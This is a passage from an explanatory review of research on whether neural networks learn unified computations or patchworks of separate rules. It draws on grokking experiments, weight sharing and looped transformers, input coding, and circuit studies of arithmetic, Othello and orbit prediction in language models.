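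Of the two main versions, one compresses a single unit's activity across many inputs, and the other compresses a whole layer's activity on a single input. Both can also compress attention weights.

In the butterfly experiment, the single-unit version had to reduce each unit's picture of 65,536 pixels to two numbers, with the unit's layer and function type as extra information. Its most successful networks had many regular units that repeated one another. In the whole-layer version, many units showed the butterfly's main outline. Some runs of each version failed to draw the butterfly properly.

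Division modulo 97 gave a numerical test, with the control runs described earlier as the baseline. The table shows the median number of steps to grokking, with the number of successful runs in brackets:

| What the organiser compresses | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 98,000 (8 of 8) | 1,255,000 (8 of 8) |
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 (8 of 8) | 11,000 (6 of 8) |
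| One unit across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8) | No median (1 of 8) |
| Attention weights on one problem | 13,000 (8 of 8) | 16,000 (8 of 8) |
| A layer's units on one problem | 31,000 (8 of 8) | 66,000 (8 of 8) |

The largest speed-ups were 12.25 times with weight decay and about 114 times without it. But the version that was 114 times faster failed to generalise in two of its eight runs, and single-unit compression failed in seven, while every control run succeeded. The penalty can therefore prevent generalisation as well as speed it up.

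In control experiments, grokking was slower in every matched comparison when the organiser learned from all the activity instead of the best-reconstructed part, which supports the selective update. But for whole-layer compression, even an organiser with fixed random weights made grokking two to three times as fast, and it beat the organiser trained on all the activity. Some of the benefit may therefore come from restricting the activity in almost any way, without a learned model of regularity.

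The speed-ups are measured in steps of the main network, not computing time. The single-unit organiser needs an input position for each of the 9,312 problems and has about 2.4 million weights, roughly six times as many as the transformer it trains. It would be impractical for a language model, whose possible inputs can't be listed. The whole-layer version avoids this problem, but Sheppard and colleagues have tested both versions only on small networks. They chose the settings by trial and error, separately for each version, and compared the results with a control that used a single strength of weight decay. Stronger decay might have made the control faster.

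### Is compressible activity a sign of shared computation?

Faster grokking doesn't show that the organiser produces unified computation, because a patchwork's activity can also be easy to compress. In the 40-unit network for g(|x|), each unit responds on one side of zero and beyond one threshold, so those two numbers are enough to describe its pattern. An organiser with a two-number bottleneck could in principle reconstruct all 40 units, and the network would have a low penalty while still needing separate machinery for each side. The repeated units in the butterfly networks raise a similar doubt, since copies are easy to compress whether or not the network uses them for different inputs.

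A unified computation can also be hard to compress. A network that applies one routine to 20 independent bits may need to keep all 20 in its hidden layer, and a two-number bottleneck would lose most of them. Division problems suit the organiser better because each consists of only two numbers. The bottleneck alone doesn't exclude memorisation, since even a memorising network's activity depends only on those two numbers, but the organiser's small decoder has difficulty reconstructing an irregular pattern from them.

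The organiser therefore measures regularity, which often accompanies shared computation but is not the same thing. Sheppard and colleagues judged their networks by accuracy, reconstruction error and how the activity patterns looked. Running the causal test on a network trained with an organiser and on an equally accurate control network would test for shared computation more directly.

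## How architecture and input coding limit the choice

Pressures towards compression can select only among solutions the network can represent. Freeborn's second condition for unification, a simple regularity that the architecture can represent, depends on choices people make before training.

A network's design can rule out patchworks, reduce the number of units the unified solution needs, or make that solution easier to reach. In the |x| example, if we give the network |x| instead of x, 3 and −3 become the same input, so a patchwork is impossible. If we keep x as the input but supply units that compute an absolute value directly, folding takes one unit instead of two, though a patchwork is still possible. We could also initialize the first layer as a fold and keep its weights trainable. Every solution then remains possible with the same number of units as before, but errors on both sides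 train the shared curve from the first step.

### One rule for every position

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in its input, for example to every small window of an image, so it can learn a local rule once and use it everywhere. Without this sharing, Elser and Lal's network had to learn the same three-cell rule separately for each of 16 cells in their Rule 30 task.

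If we write the cells as 0 or 1, we can compute s = 2 × left + centre + right. The centre cell's new value is 1 when s is 1 or 2 and 0 otherwise, and four rectifiers produce it exactly:

max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1) − max(0, s − 2) + max(0, s − 3).

This small network has 21 parameters, including biases. For a ring of 16 cells, the totals are as follows:

| Design | Parameters |
|---|---|
| 64 hidden units, each connected to every cell | 2,128 |
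| A separate small network for each cell | 336 |
| One small network applied to every cell (convolution) | 21 |

The convolution has 21 parameters regardless of the number of cells, and it cannot apply a different rule at each cell. It also learns more from each example. A row of 16 cells gives it 16 windows, which usually include most of the eight possible patterns, while a network that serves a single cell gets one window per row.

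Other symmetries work the same way. In the 40-unit network for g(|x|), we could pair each right-hand unit with a left-hand one and force both to use the same threshold and slope. The network would still have 40 units, but 40 adjustable numbers instead of 80, and the two halves could never differ.

Weight sharing also affects how we apply the causal test. The convolution stores its rule once but runs it 16 times, so changing a weight changes every cell, while changing one hidden unit's activity at one position changes only that cell. Sharing covers only the symmetry the designer built in. A convolutional image classifier has to treat a cup the same way wherever it appears, but it can still use separate machinery for upright and tilted cups.

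### Facts that a later step cannot reach

A transformer uses the same weights at every position in its input but different weights in each layer. This matters when a network has to use the same kind of knowledge twice in a row. To answer "Where was Ana's teacher born?", it has to identify Ana's teacher as Ben, then look up where Ben was born.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The training data included every fact by itself, along with two-step questions that combined facts from a fixed 95% of the total. The other 2,000 facts never appeared in a two-step question during training.

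The network had fitted its training data by about step 14,000, but at that point it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new questions about the 95% of facts. Its accuracy on these questions approached 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps, but it stayed at zero on two-step questions about the other 2,000 facts through 2 million steps.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues traced the computation by swapping hidden representations between inputs. The first five layers looked up the first fact and produced the intermediate entity (Ben, in our example), and the remaining layers looked up the second. To be usable in either step, a fact therefore needs two copies, one in the early layers and one in the late ones. Training creates the late copy only if the fact appears as the second step of some training question, which the 2,000 held-out facts never did.

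In the main run, memorising everything would mean storing 313,600 answers, 40,000 for the facts and 273,600 for the two-step questions. The two-step circuit stores at most 78,000, because it keeps all the facts in early layers and up to 38,000 of them again in later layers. Wang and colleagues say the network eventually switches to the circuit because of this difference, and stronger weight decay did make it switch sooner. But the circuit is still a patchwork in which most facts are stored twice. A unified solution would store only 40,000 answers, but an ordinary transformer can't reach it by compressing further, because the weights of an early layer never run again later in the same pass.

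The same kind of transformer did generalise when it compared two people's ages. It handled facts that had never appeared in a training comparison, although again only after training far beyond the point of fitting its data. It can look up both ages at the same time, in the same early layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. The ordinary transformer can therefore reuse stored facts in parallel but not in sequence.

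### Sharing weights between early and late layers

When Wang and colleagues made the last four layers use the same weights as the first four, the network began to answer two-step questions about the held-out facts, though it learned this much more slowly than the ordinary questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment and separated the questions by which of their two facts was held out:

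| Held out from two-step training | Ordinary transformer | Shared layers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | Perfect after long training | 1.00 |
| First fact only | Improves late in training | 0.97 |
| Second fact only | Near chance | 0.97 |
| Both facts | Near chance | 0.84 |

The ordinary transformer fails when the second fact is held out, as we would expect if the late layers have no copy of it. Zhang and colleagues found that when the network answers a question about a single fact, the early layers find the answer and the late layers pass it on. The late layers are therefore not trained to look that fact up. When the researchers trained only the late layers on hidden representations of the held-out facts, in effect supplying the missing second copy, accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially.

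Shared weights remove the need for that copy, but only if the intermediate entity arrives in a form the early layers can process. Zhang and colleagues compared the network's representation of the entity halfway through the computation with its early representation of the same entity when given as input. The cosine similarity was 0.81 with shared layers and about zero in the ordinary transformer. On natural-language questions built from real facts, the network with shared layers scored 0.79 when the second fact was held out and 0.66 when both were.

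### Looped transformers

A looped, or depth-recurrent, transformer runs the same block of layers several times. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer block on two-step questions of the same kind. With one pass through the block, the network failed completely on the held-out facts. With two passes, it learned to combine them after about 7,000 epochs, and with four passes, after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes, never succeeded, so extra depth doesn't explain the improvement.

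Networks trained on questions of up to 12 steps could also answer longer ones if they were allowed more passes than in training. A network that used six passes in training reached 14 steps, and one that used eight reached 19. This is good evidence of reuse, because a network with a separate copy of the lookup for each step would have had no copy for step 13. The benefit of extra passes was limited, because the right answer's lead over the other answers peaked and then shrank as the passes continued, an effect known as overthinking.

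A loop doesn't guarantee that the network repeats the intended step. In an earlier version of the experiment, looped networks trained on up to 40 steps seemed to handle 80. But when Kohli and colleagues swapped hidden representations between questions, they found that only the last few relations had much effect on the answer. The networks had learned a heuristic for predicting the answer from the end of the question. This worked because different chains tend to merge in a random web of facts. If Ana and Carl have the same teacher, every later step gives the same result for both, so after many steps the starting point hardly matters. The researchers removed the shortcut by changing the facts so that no relation led from two entities to the same one.

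Looping can also help when an ordinary network is able to represent a solution but has trouble finding it. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, gave transformers a list of links that joined 16 nodes in a cycle, in shuffled order. The network had to follow the links for up to 15 steps from a given node. One design ran a four-layer block eight times and had 3.2 million parameters. The other had 32 separate layers and 25.7 million parameters. The table shows how many of five runs solved the task:

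| Learning rate | Four layers, eight passes | 32 separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

The second row shows that separate layers can do the task, but over a narrower range of learning rates. The top row alone might have led us to conclude that they couldn't. The designs differed in more than weight sharing, because the looped network also had a learned signal marking each pass, and its layers started with their output weights at zero. Kohli and colleagues also started these weights at zero for stability, and their results varied greatly from seed to seed when they didn't.

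### How numbers enter the network

Input coding can make a patchwork harder to build even when the architecture stays the same. Modular addition usually uses one-hot coding, in which each number has its own input unit that is 1 for that number and 0 for all others. With n = 113, two numbers take 226 input units.

Prieto and colleagues replaced each one-hot code with a random string of 14 bits, so two numbers took up 28 input units. Their network had only memorised when it used one-hot codes and no weight decay, but with the shorter codes its accuracy on training and unseen pairs rose together.

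The random codes contain no information about order or addition, so they didn't help the network by revealing the structure of the task. Prieto and colleagues attribute the change to the difficulty of memorising inputs with fewer dimensions. With one-hot codes, the first-layer weights for the number 7 change only when an example contains a 7, so the network can adjust its response to 7 without disturbing the other numbers. With random bits, each input unit is active for about half of the numbers, so adjusting the response to 7 also changes the response to many others. The network can still memorise, since every number has a different code, but this takes more computation in the later layers.

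The network generalised faster in the experiment, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether it used one shared computation. The result also complicates Freeborn's use of modular addition as evidence, because the long period of memorisation depends partly on the usual way of coding the numbers.

### Digits and tokens in language models

Language models receive text in chunks called tokens, and some models group digits in threes from the left. The sum 8,302 + 4,519 = 12,821 then looks like this:

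- Grouped from the left: 830 2 + 451 9 = 128 21
- Grouped from the right: 8 302 + 4 519 = 12 821

To add 8302 and 4519 with digits grouped from the right, a model can add 302 and 519 to get the last token, then 8 and 4 to get the first. With grouping from the left, the tokens of the answer don't line up with those of the question. The value of a token also depends on the length of the number. In 123456 the token 456 counts ones, in 1234567 it counts tens and in 12345678 hundreds. *IGC* (2025), which describes a calculator module for language models, makes the same point about Llama 3.1, which groups from the left and so needs information from elsewhere in the number to know a digit's place value. This is harder to learn. A model could work out the length first and then use one procedure for all numbers, or it could learn separate heuristics for different lengths.

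In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) tested how much digit grouping matters by adding commas to the numbers, which forced two OpenAI models to group digits from the right. Accuracy on addition rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. When the models grouped from the left, their errors followed regular patterns, so they were not simply guessing.

Singh and Strouse added the commas only to the questions they gave to already trained models, so the experiment shows that the models' existing procedures depended on alignment. It doesn't show that training with better grouping would have produced a more unified solution. They also found that the gap narrowed in larger models, which may be better at overcoming an awkward input coding.

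Training models with different input codings gives more direct evidence. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites controlled experiments by Yang and colleagues (2024) in which models consistently did arithmetic better with single-digit tokens. One reason may be that single digits form only 100 pairs, whose sums can be reused in every column of a long addition. Three-digit groups form a million pairs, so a model is unlikely to see them all and has to learn some of the structure inside each token. But better arithmetic could also come from a more complete set of heuristics, so these scores can't show how the models add.

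### What width and depth provide

Adding units to a layer gives a network room for more separate pieces, but the extra units can also all contribute to one solution. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) analyses idealised networks for modular addition in which each hidden unit responds to the input numbers in a wave pattern with a random offset. Each unit gives only noisy evidence about the answer, but the noise averages out when the network sums across units. The paper proves that accuracy almost surely becomes perfect as the width grows without limit.

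Width can also change which shared computation a network learns. Zhong and colleagues found sharp transitions between the clock and pizza algorithms when they varied either the width or the strength of attention. They told the two apart by measuring how much the right answer's logit depended on the distance between the two numbers, on a scale from 0 (distance accounts for all the variation) to 1 (it accounts for none). Their typical pizza network scored 0.17 and their typical clock network 0.85. Both algorithms are unified, so these transitions are not changes from a patchwork to a unified solution.

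Depth allows later layers to reuse what earlier ones have computed, but separate layers can also learn separate copies of the same computation. Sesodia and colleagues varied the number of separate layers by changing the size of a repeated block while keeping the total computation at 32 layers. At a learning rate of 0.001, blocks of two, four or eight layers solved the task in at least four of five runs. A block of 16 layers run twice never did, and neither did 32 separate layers. Some depth was still necessary, because no network with a total of eight layers or fewer succeeded.

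They also trained simple classifiers to read the intermediate nodes from the hidden representations. In the network with a repeated four-layer block, each node on the path became readable a few layers after the previous one. On a four-step question, a successful network with 32 separate layers had no readable node beyond the starting one for the first 25 layers. All three intermediate nodes and the answer became readable between layers 26 and 30. These readings show when the information becomes available, but they don't show how the layers produce it. If the separate layers follow the links one after another, each needs its own copy of the operation, whereas the looped network can reuse the same weights.

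### Why many linear regions can come from one computation

The flat facets of a rectifier network, called its linear regions, meet where a rectifier switches on or off. These regions needn't be separate patches, because a network can have too few parameters to set each facet independently. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 40 rectifiers, the 40 boundary lines can divide the plane into as many as 821 regions. Describing 821 independent facets would take 2,463 numbers, three for each. The network has only 161 parameters, and moving one boundary changes every region along it.

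In a deep network, a single operation can produce far more regions. Take

t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. It has two straight pieces. Feeding the output back into the same function gives four pieces, and ten passes give 1,024. A looped network can store this one function with two rectifiers, and changing one of its weights alters pieces across the whole curve. A network with a single hidden layer needs over a thousand rectifiers to draw the same curve, with a separate threshold for every bend. The two have the same linear regions, but only the looped one has a shared computation.

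### When the assumed regularity is missing

Built-in structure does harm when the data lack the regularity it assumes. Suppose the right output is 5 at x = 3 and 1 at x = −3. A network that receives only |x| must give the same output for both. The best shared output is 3, which leaves a squared error of 4 at each point. More training or more units can't reduce that error.

Any target h(x) is the sum of a symmetric part, [h(x) + h(−x)]/2, and an antisymmetric part, [h(x) − h(−x)]/2. If x and −x are equally common, a network with built-in symmetry can fit only the symmetric part, and its lowest possible loss is the average square of the antisymmetric part. For the nearly symmetric Picbreeder skull, this loss would be small but never zero. Sharing across positions has the same drawback, since a network that applies one rule to each digit and adds up the results can't distinguish 12 from 21.

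Looping has a different drawback for language models, because much of what they have to learn consists of unrelated facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without looping, although looping greatly improved their ability to combine facts. At that rate, of the two networks that followed links around a cycle, the looped one could store about 6 million bits, compared with about 51 million for the other.

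Larger comparisons give similar results. According to *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), looped models trained with the same amount of computation as ordinary ones have higher overall loss and do worse on factual knowledge, but match or beat them on reasoning tests. *Tying the Loop* (2026) cites a finding that an extra pass through a block adds substantially less than an extra block with its own weights. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that weight sharing alone did not make loss fall faster as models grow.

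A designer can also encourage weight sharing without enforcing it. Kohli and colleagues describe a proposal by Saunshi and colleagues (2025) to add a penalty that draws the weights of certain layers towards each other. The layers can still differ where the data require it. The penalty improved the trade-off between reasoning and recalling facts.

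## What has been found inside language models and game-playing models

Researchers have studied whether large trained models are patchworks by tracing and altering the circuits inside them, and by testing them on inputs where a patchwork and a unified solution should give different answers. Most of the circuit evidence concerns addition in language models, where we know that a shared computation exists.

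### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four language models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) short problems such as 226 − 68, covering all four basic operations. They used activation patching to find the parts that matter. They ran a model on one problem, replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, and measured how far the answer shifted.

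In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position in the text. Feedforward layers in the second half of the model then produced the answer there. When researchers replaced the activity of everything outside this circuit with its average, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the correct answer's logit.

Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for a language model to do arithmetic. One of these neurons responds to subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this favors the correct answer, 158, but also the other numbers in the range. If other neurons raise the logits of numbers ending in 8, then 158, 168 and 178 get both increases, and a third heuristic can separate them. The paper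 calls the whole collection a "bag of heuristics".

They defined types of heuristic by looking at the neurons' activity, then used an automatic test to match neurons to types. The test matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Removing all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems where that heuristic applied, and by less on other problems.

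The researchers also examined Pythia-6.9B during training, from step 23,000, when it could already do arithmetic well, to step 143,000. The final heuristics accumulated gradually, and removing 25 heuristic neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The researchers saw no sign of the switch to a different mechanism that occurs in grokking. This fits Freeborn's claim that patchworks are stable, if the heuristics really are a patchwork.

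### Rotation in the same models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, add two numbers from 0 to 99. They described a method much closer to the clock algorithm from modular addition. Each model represents a number partly by its position on a line and partly by its angle on several circles, a combination they call a generalised helix. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so all numbers with the same last digit share an angle on the circle with period 10.

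To add 36 and 59, a model can add their angles on each circle:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum | What the sum indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | An odd number |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | A number ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

As in modular addition, the extra circles help to separate neighbouring answers, which are only 3.6° apart on the last one.

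Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this structure. They gave it an addition problem with the wrong first number, then inserted the activity for the right one. Inserting the full activity raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.34. Inserting a fitted helix, which describes a number with only nine values, raised it by up to 7.21. They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers' helices to the last position, feedforward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that into an answer.

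In "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition," the researchers could not isolate how the middle layers combine the angles that represent the two numbers. They also say that rotation may be only one of several methods a model uses to add, since the helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B.

### Whether the findings conflict

The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 looks like a heuristic on its own, but it also covers one part of the circle with period 10. Together, neurons that cover different parts can represent any angle. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons rise and fall with the same periods as the circles. In McCracken and colleagues' networks for modular addition, the neurons formed a single scheme in much the same way.

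Removing the neurons for one type of heuristic can't show whether a model's neurons act as independent rules or together represent a circle, with each covering part of it. In either case, the removal would do the most harm to the answers those neurons cover.

Researchers still disagree somewhat about how unified a model's arithmetic is. Nikankin and colleagues regard the circular features as only part of a larger mechanism, and they found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix explained addition well, but it did worse than a standard statistical summary of the model's activity on whole-number division and multiplication by 1.5. A model could have a fairly unified method for addition and a looser collection of rules for other operations.

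Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found elements of both descriptions in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's feedforward neurons with a larger set of more interpretable features, traced how these affected one another, and tested the results by intervening on the original model. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is near 92. Another has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which indicates an answer ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

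Both pathways contribute to the same sum, so they aren't patches. The second pathway contains something like a patchwork, a memorised table with separate entries for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. But the table needs at most 100 entries to give the last digit of any of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

*Close enough?* (2026) cites a finding by Baeumel and colleagues that language models add units, tens and hundreds with separate circuits, even when a three-digit number is a single token. This looks like a patchwork, because each column needs the same digit addition. But a transformer shares weights between token positions, not between digits inside one token, so it may be unable to reuse one circuit for all three columns at once. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists further evidence for both algorithms and heuristics, including attention heads that handle carrying.

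### One adder in several contexts

A model could also have one tidy circuit for adding written sums and a separate circuit for every other use of addition. Kumar and colleagues worry about this kind of fracture because if a network does arithmetic with one module for calculus and another for physics, learning a better method in calculus will not help it in physics.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence against such a split. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The same component therefore affected the last digit even where no sum was written.

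*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a more thorough test on Llama-3.1-8B, using ordinary sums and questions such as "what month is six months after August?", with similar questions about weekdays and hours. To answer the August question, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does not move six steps around a circle, although its representations of the months form one.

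To show this, the researchers took the activity that 6 + 8 produced in the middle of the model and inserted it into questions about months. The model then answered February about as reliably as it answers ordinary month questions. When they instead inserted the activity from "six months after August" into a different sum, the model tended to answer 14 or, oddly, 114. Across such tests with months, it gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

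These swaps alone don't prove that the model has one adder, because two separate adders could write their results in the same form and later layers could read either one. Feucht and colleagues found the missing evidence in the 28 neurons in layer 18 that write the sum, about 0.2% of that layer's feedforward neurons. With one exception, the neurons that mattered for months, weekdays and hours were all among these 28, and they responded in similar patterns in every task. Removing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other feedforward neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

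Many of the model's mistakes happen after the addition. Asked for the month twenty months after October, it can compute 30 correctly and then fail to convert 30 to June. The swaps recovered the right sum in 63% of the month questions it got wrong. The model can therefore answer wrongly even when it has correctly done the addition it shares across tasks, because it doesn't always convert the sum into the right output.

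This is the clearest evidence of reuse in a language model's arithmetic, but it covers only one model and only questions that require addition. All the language models in these circuit studies date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't assume that the stronger models of 2026 add the same way.

### The board inside an Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc flips every straight run of the opponent's discs between it and another disc of the player's own colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board state. They could still read the state of each square from the model's activity, and when they altered that activity to change a disc's encoded colour, the predicted moves changed accordingly.

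This is evidence of a shared representation of the board, because many possible moves depend on the same square. It doesn't show how the model keeps the board up to date. A unified method would follow each line from the new disc until it reached another of the player's discs. A patchwork could have a separate rule for every combination of starting square, direction and length. There are 960 such combinations, excluding those that start on the four squares occupied at the beginning of the game.

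*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), cited by Nikankin and colleagues, found that such a model relies on many heuristics to predict legal moves. Both findings can be true, just as a company might have one ledger that every department reads but a different clerk and set of rules for each type of entry. Changing an entry in the ledger would affect every department, while removing one clerk would affect only one type of entry.

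The model's input also makes a unified method hard to find. Each square has its own token, and nothing in the tokens shows that two squares are neighbours or that a diagonal in one corner works like a diagonal in another. The transformer shares weights across positions in the list of moves, not across squares on the board.

The outcome also depends on the training games. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) compares a model trained on synthetic games with one trained on championship games. The researchers repeatedly replaced a model's move with another legal one to see whether it could keep making legal moves. The model trained on synthetic games still made almost no illegal moves, while the other failed immediately. Championship players avoid most legal moves, so their games probably did little to train the second model on how the board works in unusual positions.

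### Two routes to the same street corner

In the same study, Vafa and others tested transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in New York City. If two routes reach the same junction on the way to the same destination, the same directions should be possible from there. The researchers measured how often a model treats two such routes alike, which they call compression precision.

A model trained on random routes scored 100% when the researchers checked only the next turn, which would have suggested that it had a perfect map. The score fell to 50% when they also checked longer continuations. In half of the cases, the model accepted some sequence of turns after one route but rejected it after the other.

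This resembles a fractured representation, in which the model has several versions of one junction, depending on the route. But a unified method with small errors could produce the same result. Suppose a model keeps one running estimate of its position, and the estimate drifts slightly with each turn. Two routes to the same junction would leave it with slightly different estimates, and the difference might matter only several turns later. To tell these explanations apart, we would have to swap the model's representation of the junction between the two routes and see whether its later directions change to match.

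### Planets without Newton

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a behavioural test called an inductive bias probe. They repeatedly train a model further on small data sets that depend on some underlying state, such as the position on an Othello board, and examine how the model extends what it has learned to new inputs.

In the simplest version, the researchers give every board a random label, 0 or 1, and train the model on a few examples. They then compute two scores:

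- How often the model gives the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board.
- How often it gives different labels to lists that lead to different boards.

A model that labels everything 1 gets a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the second, so both are needed. In Othello, the models tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next rather than the whole board, treating two different boards alike if they allowed the same moves.

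Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted orbits accurately even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Its force predictions were poor, and the formula they found to describe them looked nothing like Newton's law. They also got different formulas for different parts of the data, and concluded that the model had learned piecemeal heuristics.

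In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the training set-up caused much of this failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the model initially represented neighbouring positions no more similarly than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had recovered only a rough map of space. The best linear readout of a coordinate had an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect, and a circular orbit became a blurred cloud of points. From smaller experiments, they estimated that doubling the number of intervals requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally accurate.

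They then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the earlier positions during training largely fixed this, because the network learned to correct for imperfect inputs. What it learned then depended on how many earlier positions it could use:

| Positions available | Readout of force (R²) | Readout of the ellipse (R²) |
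|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse to the path and continue along it, as Kepler would have done. With only two, it can use Newton's method, in which the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

Suppose a planet circles the sun at radius 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. If the planet is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step earlier, the formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987) as its next position. The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

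Fitting an ellipse is also a unified solution, because the same method works for every orbit in the training data. A network that uses it may predict forces badly without being a patchwork. Vafa and colleagues found several different force formulas, which is better evidence of a patchwork but not conclusive, because a model with no representation of force may learn a different poor approximation from each small sample of forces it is trained on.

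The ellipse method also predicted long paths more accurately, because it is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore did not favor Newton's law, and Liu and colleagues had to withhold information to make the network learn it. Their readouts show that force is present in the network's activity, but not whether the network uses it. An intervention could test this. If the network does use force, doubling the represented acceleration in the example above should move the next predicted position about 0.04 closer to the sun.

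### Similar representations in different models

Some researchers are optimistic because different models closely resemble one another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues argue that models trained on different data, even different kinds such as text and images, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A representation that serves many tasks has to satisfy many constraints, so fewer representations should be suitable as models become more general.

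To measure convergence, researchers give two models the same inputs, or matching ones such as a picture and its caption. Within each model, they measure how similar the activity is for every pair of inputs. The two models agree to the extent that these similarities match. This method can compare models of different sizes, whose neurons don't correspond. Ziyin and Chuang cite a figure of around 0.2 out of 1 for real models, which is far from complete agreement.

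Convergence is evidence against a patchwork in which each network divides its inputs in arbitrary places, because two networks trained separately should then end up with different patches, and their tables should differ. It doesn't rule out patches that follow the data. Models trained on similar text might all learn common cases one way and rare cases another, and their tables would then match even though no model reuses the same computation for both.

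The |x| example shows that the measurement can miss a patchwork. In the second layer of the 22-unit network, 3 and −3 produce identical activity, so their similarity is 1. In the 40-unit network they activate different units, and their similarity is 0. Any two copies of the 40-unit network have the same similarity table, so comparing them gives a perfect match even though both are patchworks. Detecting the patchwork requires comparing the activity for 3 and −3 within a single network.

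*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that different language models develop similar representations of numbers, but that these can have fundamentally different functional structures. In models trained only on addition, the representations also depended on how the answer was split into tokens. When an answer took several three-digit tokens, the model had to compute sums modulo 1,000, and it developed circular representations. When the answer fit into one token, several strategies worked, and the representations varied with the training method.

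A model may have a regular representation that it doesn't use in the computation we expect. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months as a circle, which could support addition modulo 12. But Feucht and colleagues found that where the model combines a month with the number of months to add, it uses circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal numbers. They found no circle of months there.

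### The effect of scale

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features that they classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. They then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English question. The model gave a synonym in the appropriate language each time, but the inserted features had to be about four times as active as usual.

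They also measured sharing on translated paragraphs by dividing the number of features active in both languages by the number active in either. If 100 features respond to the English version, 100 respond to the French, and 50 respond to both, the score is 50/150, or 33%. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of features that a smaller model did. The difference was especially large for languages with different scripts.

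This supports the view that larger models become more unified, at least in the middle layers, where most of the sharing occurs. But the comparison covers only two models, and overlap in features is weaker evidence than an intervention, because two separate circuits can respond to the same feature.

Evidence from behaviour is harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues illustrated their hypothesis with prompts to GPT-3 and GPT-4o, but both models are now old, and we can't infer from their mistakes what later models do. Correct answers to the same prompts from a newer model wouldn't refute the hypothesis either.

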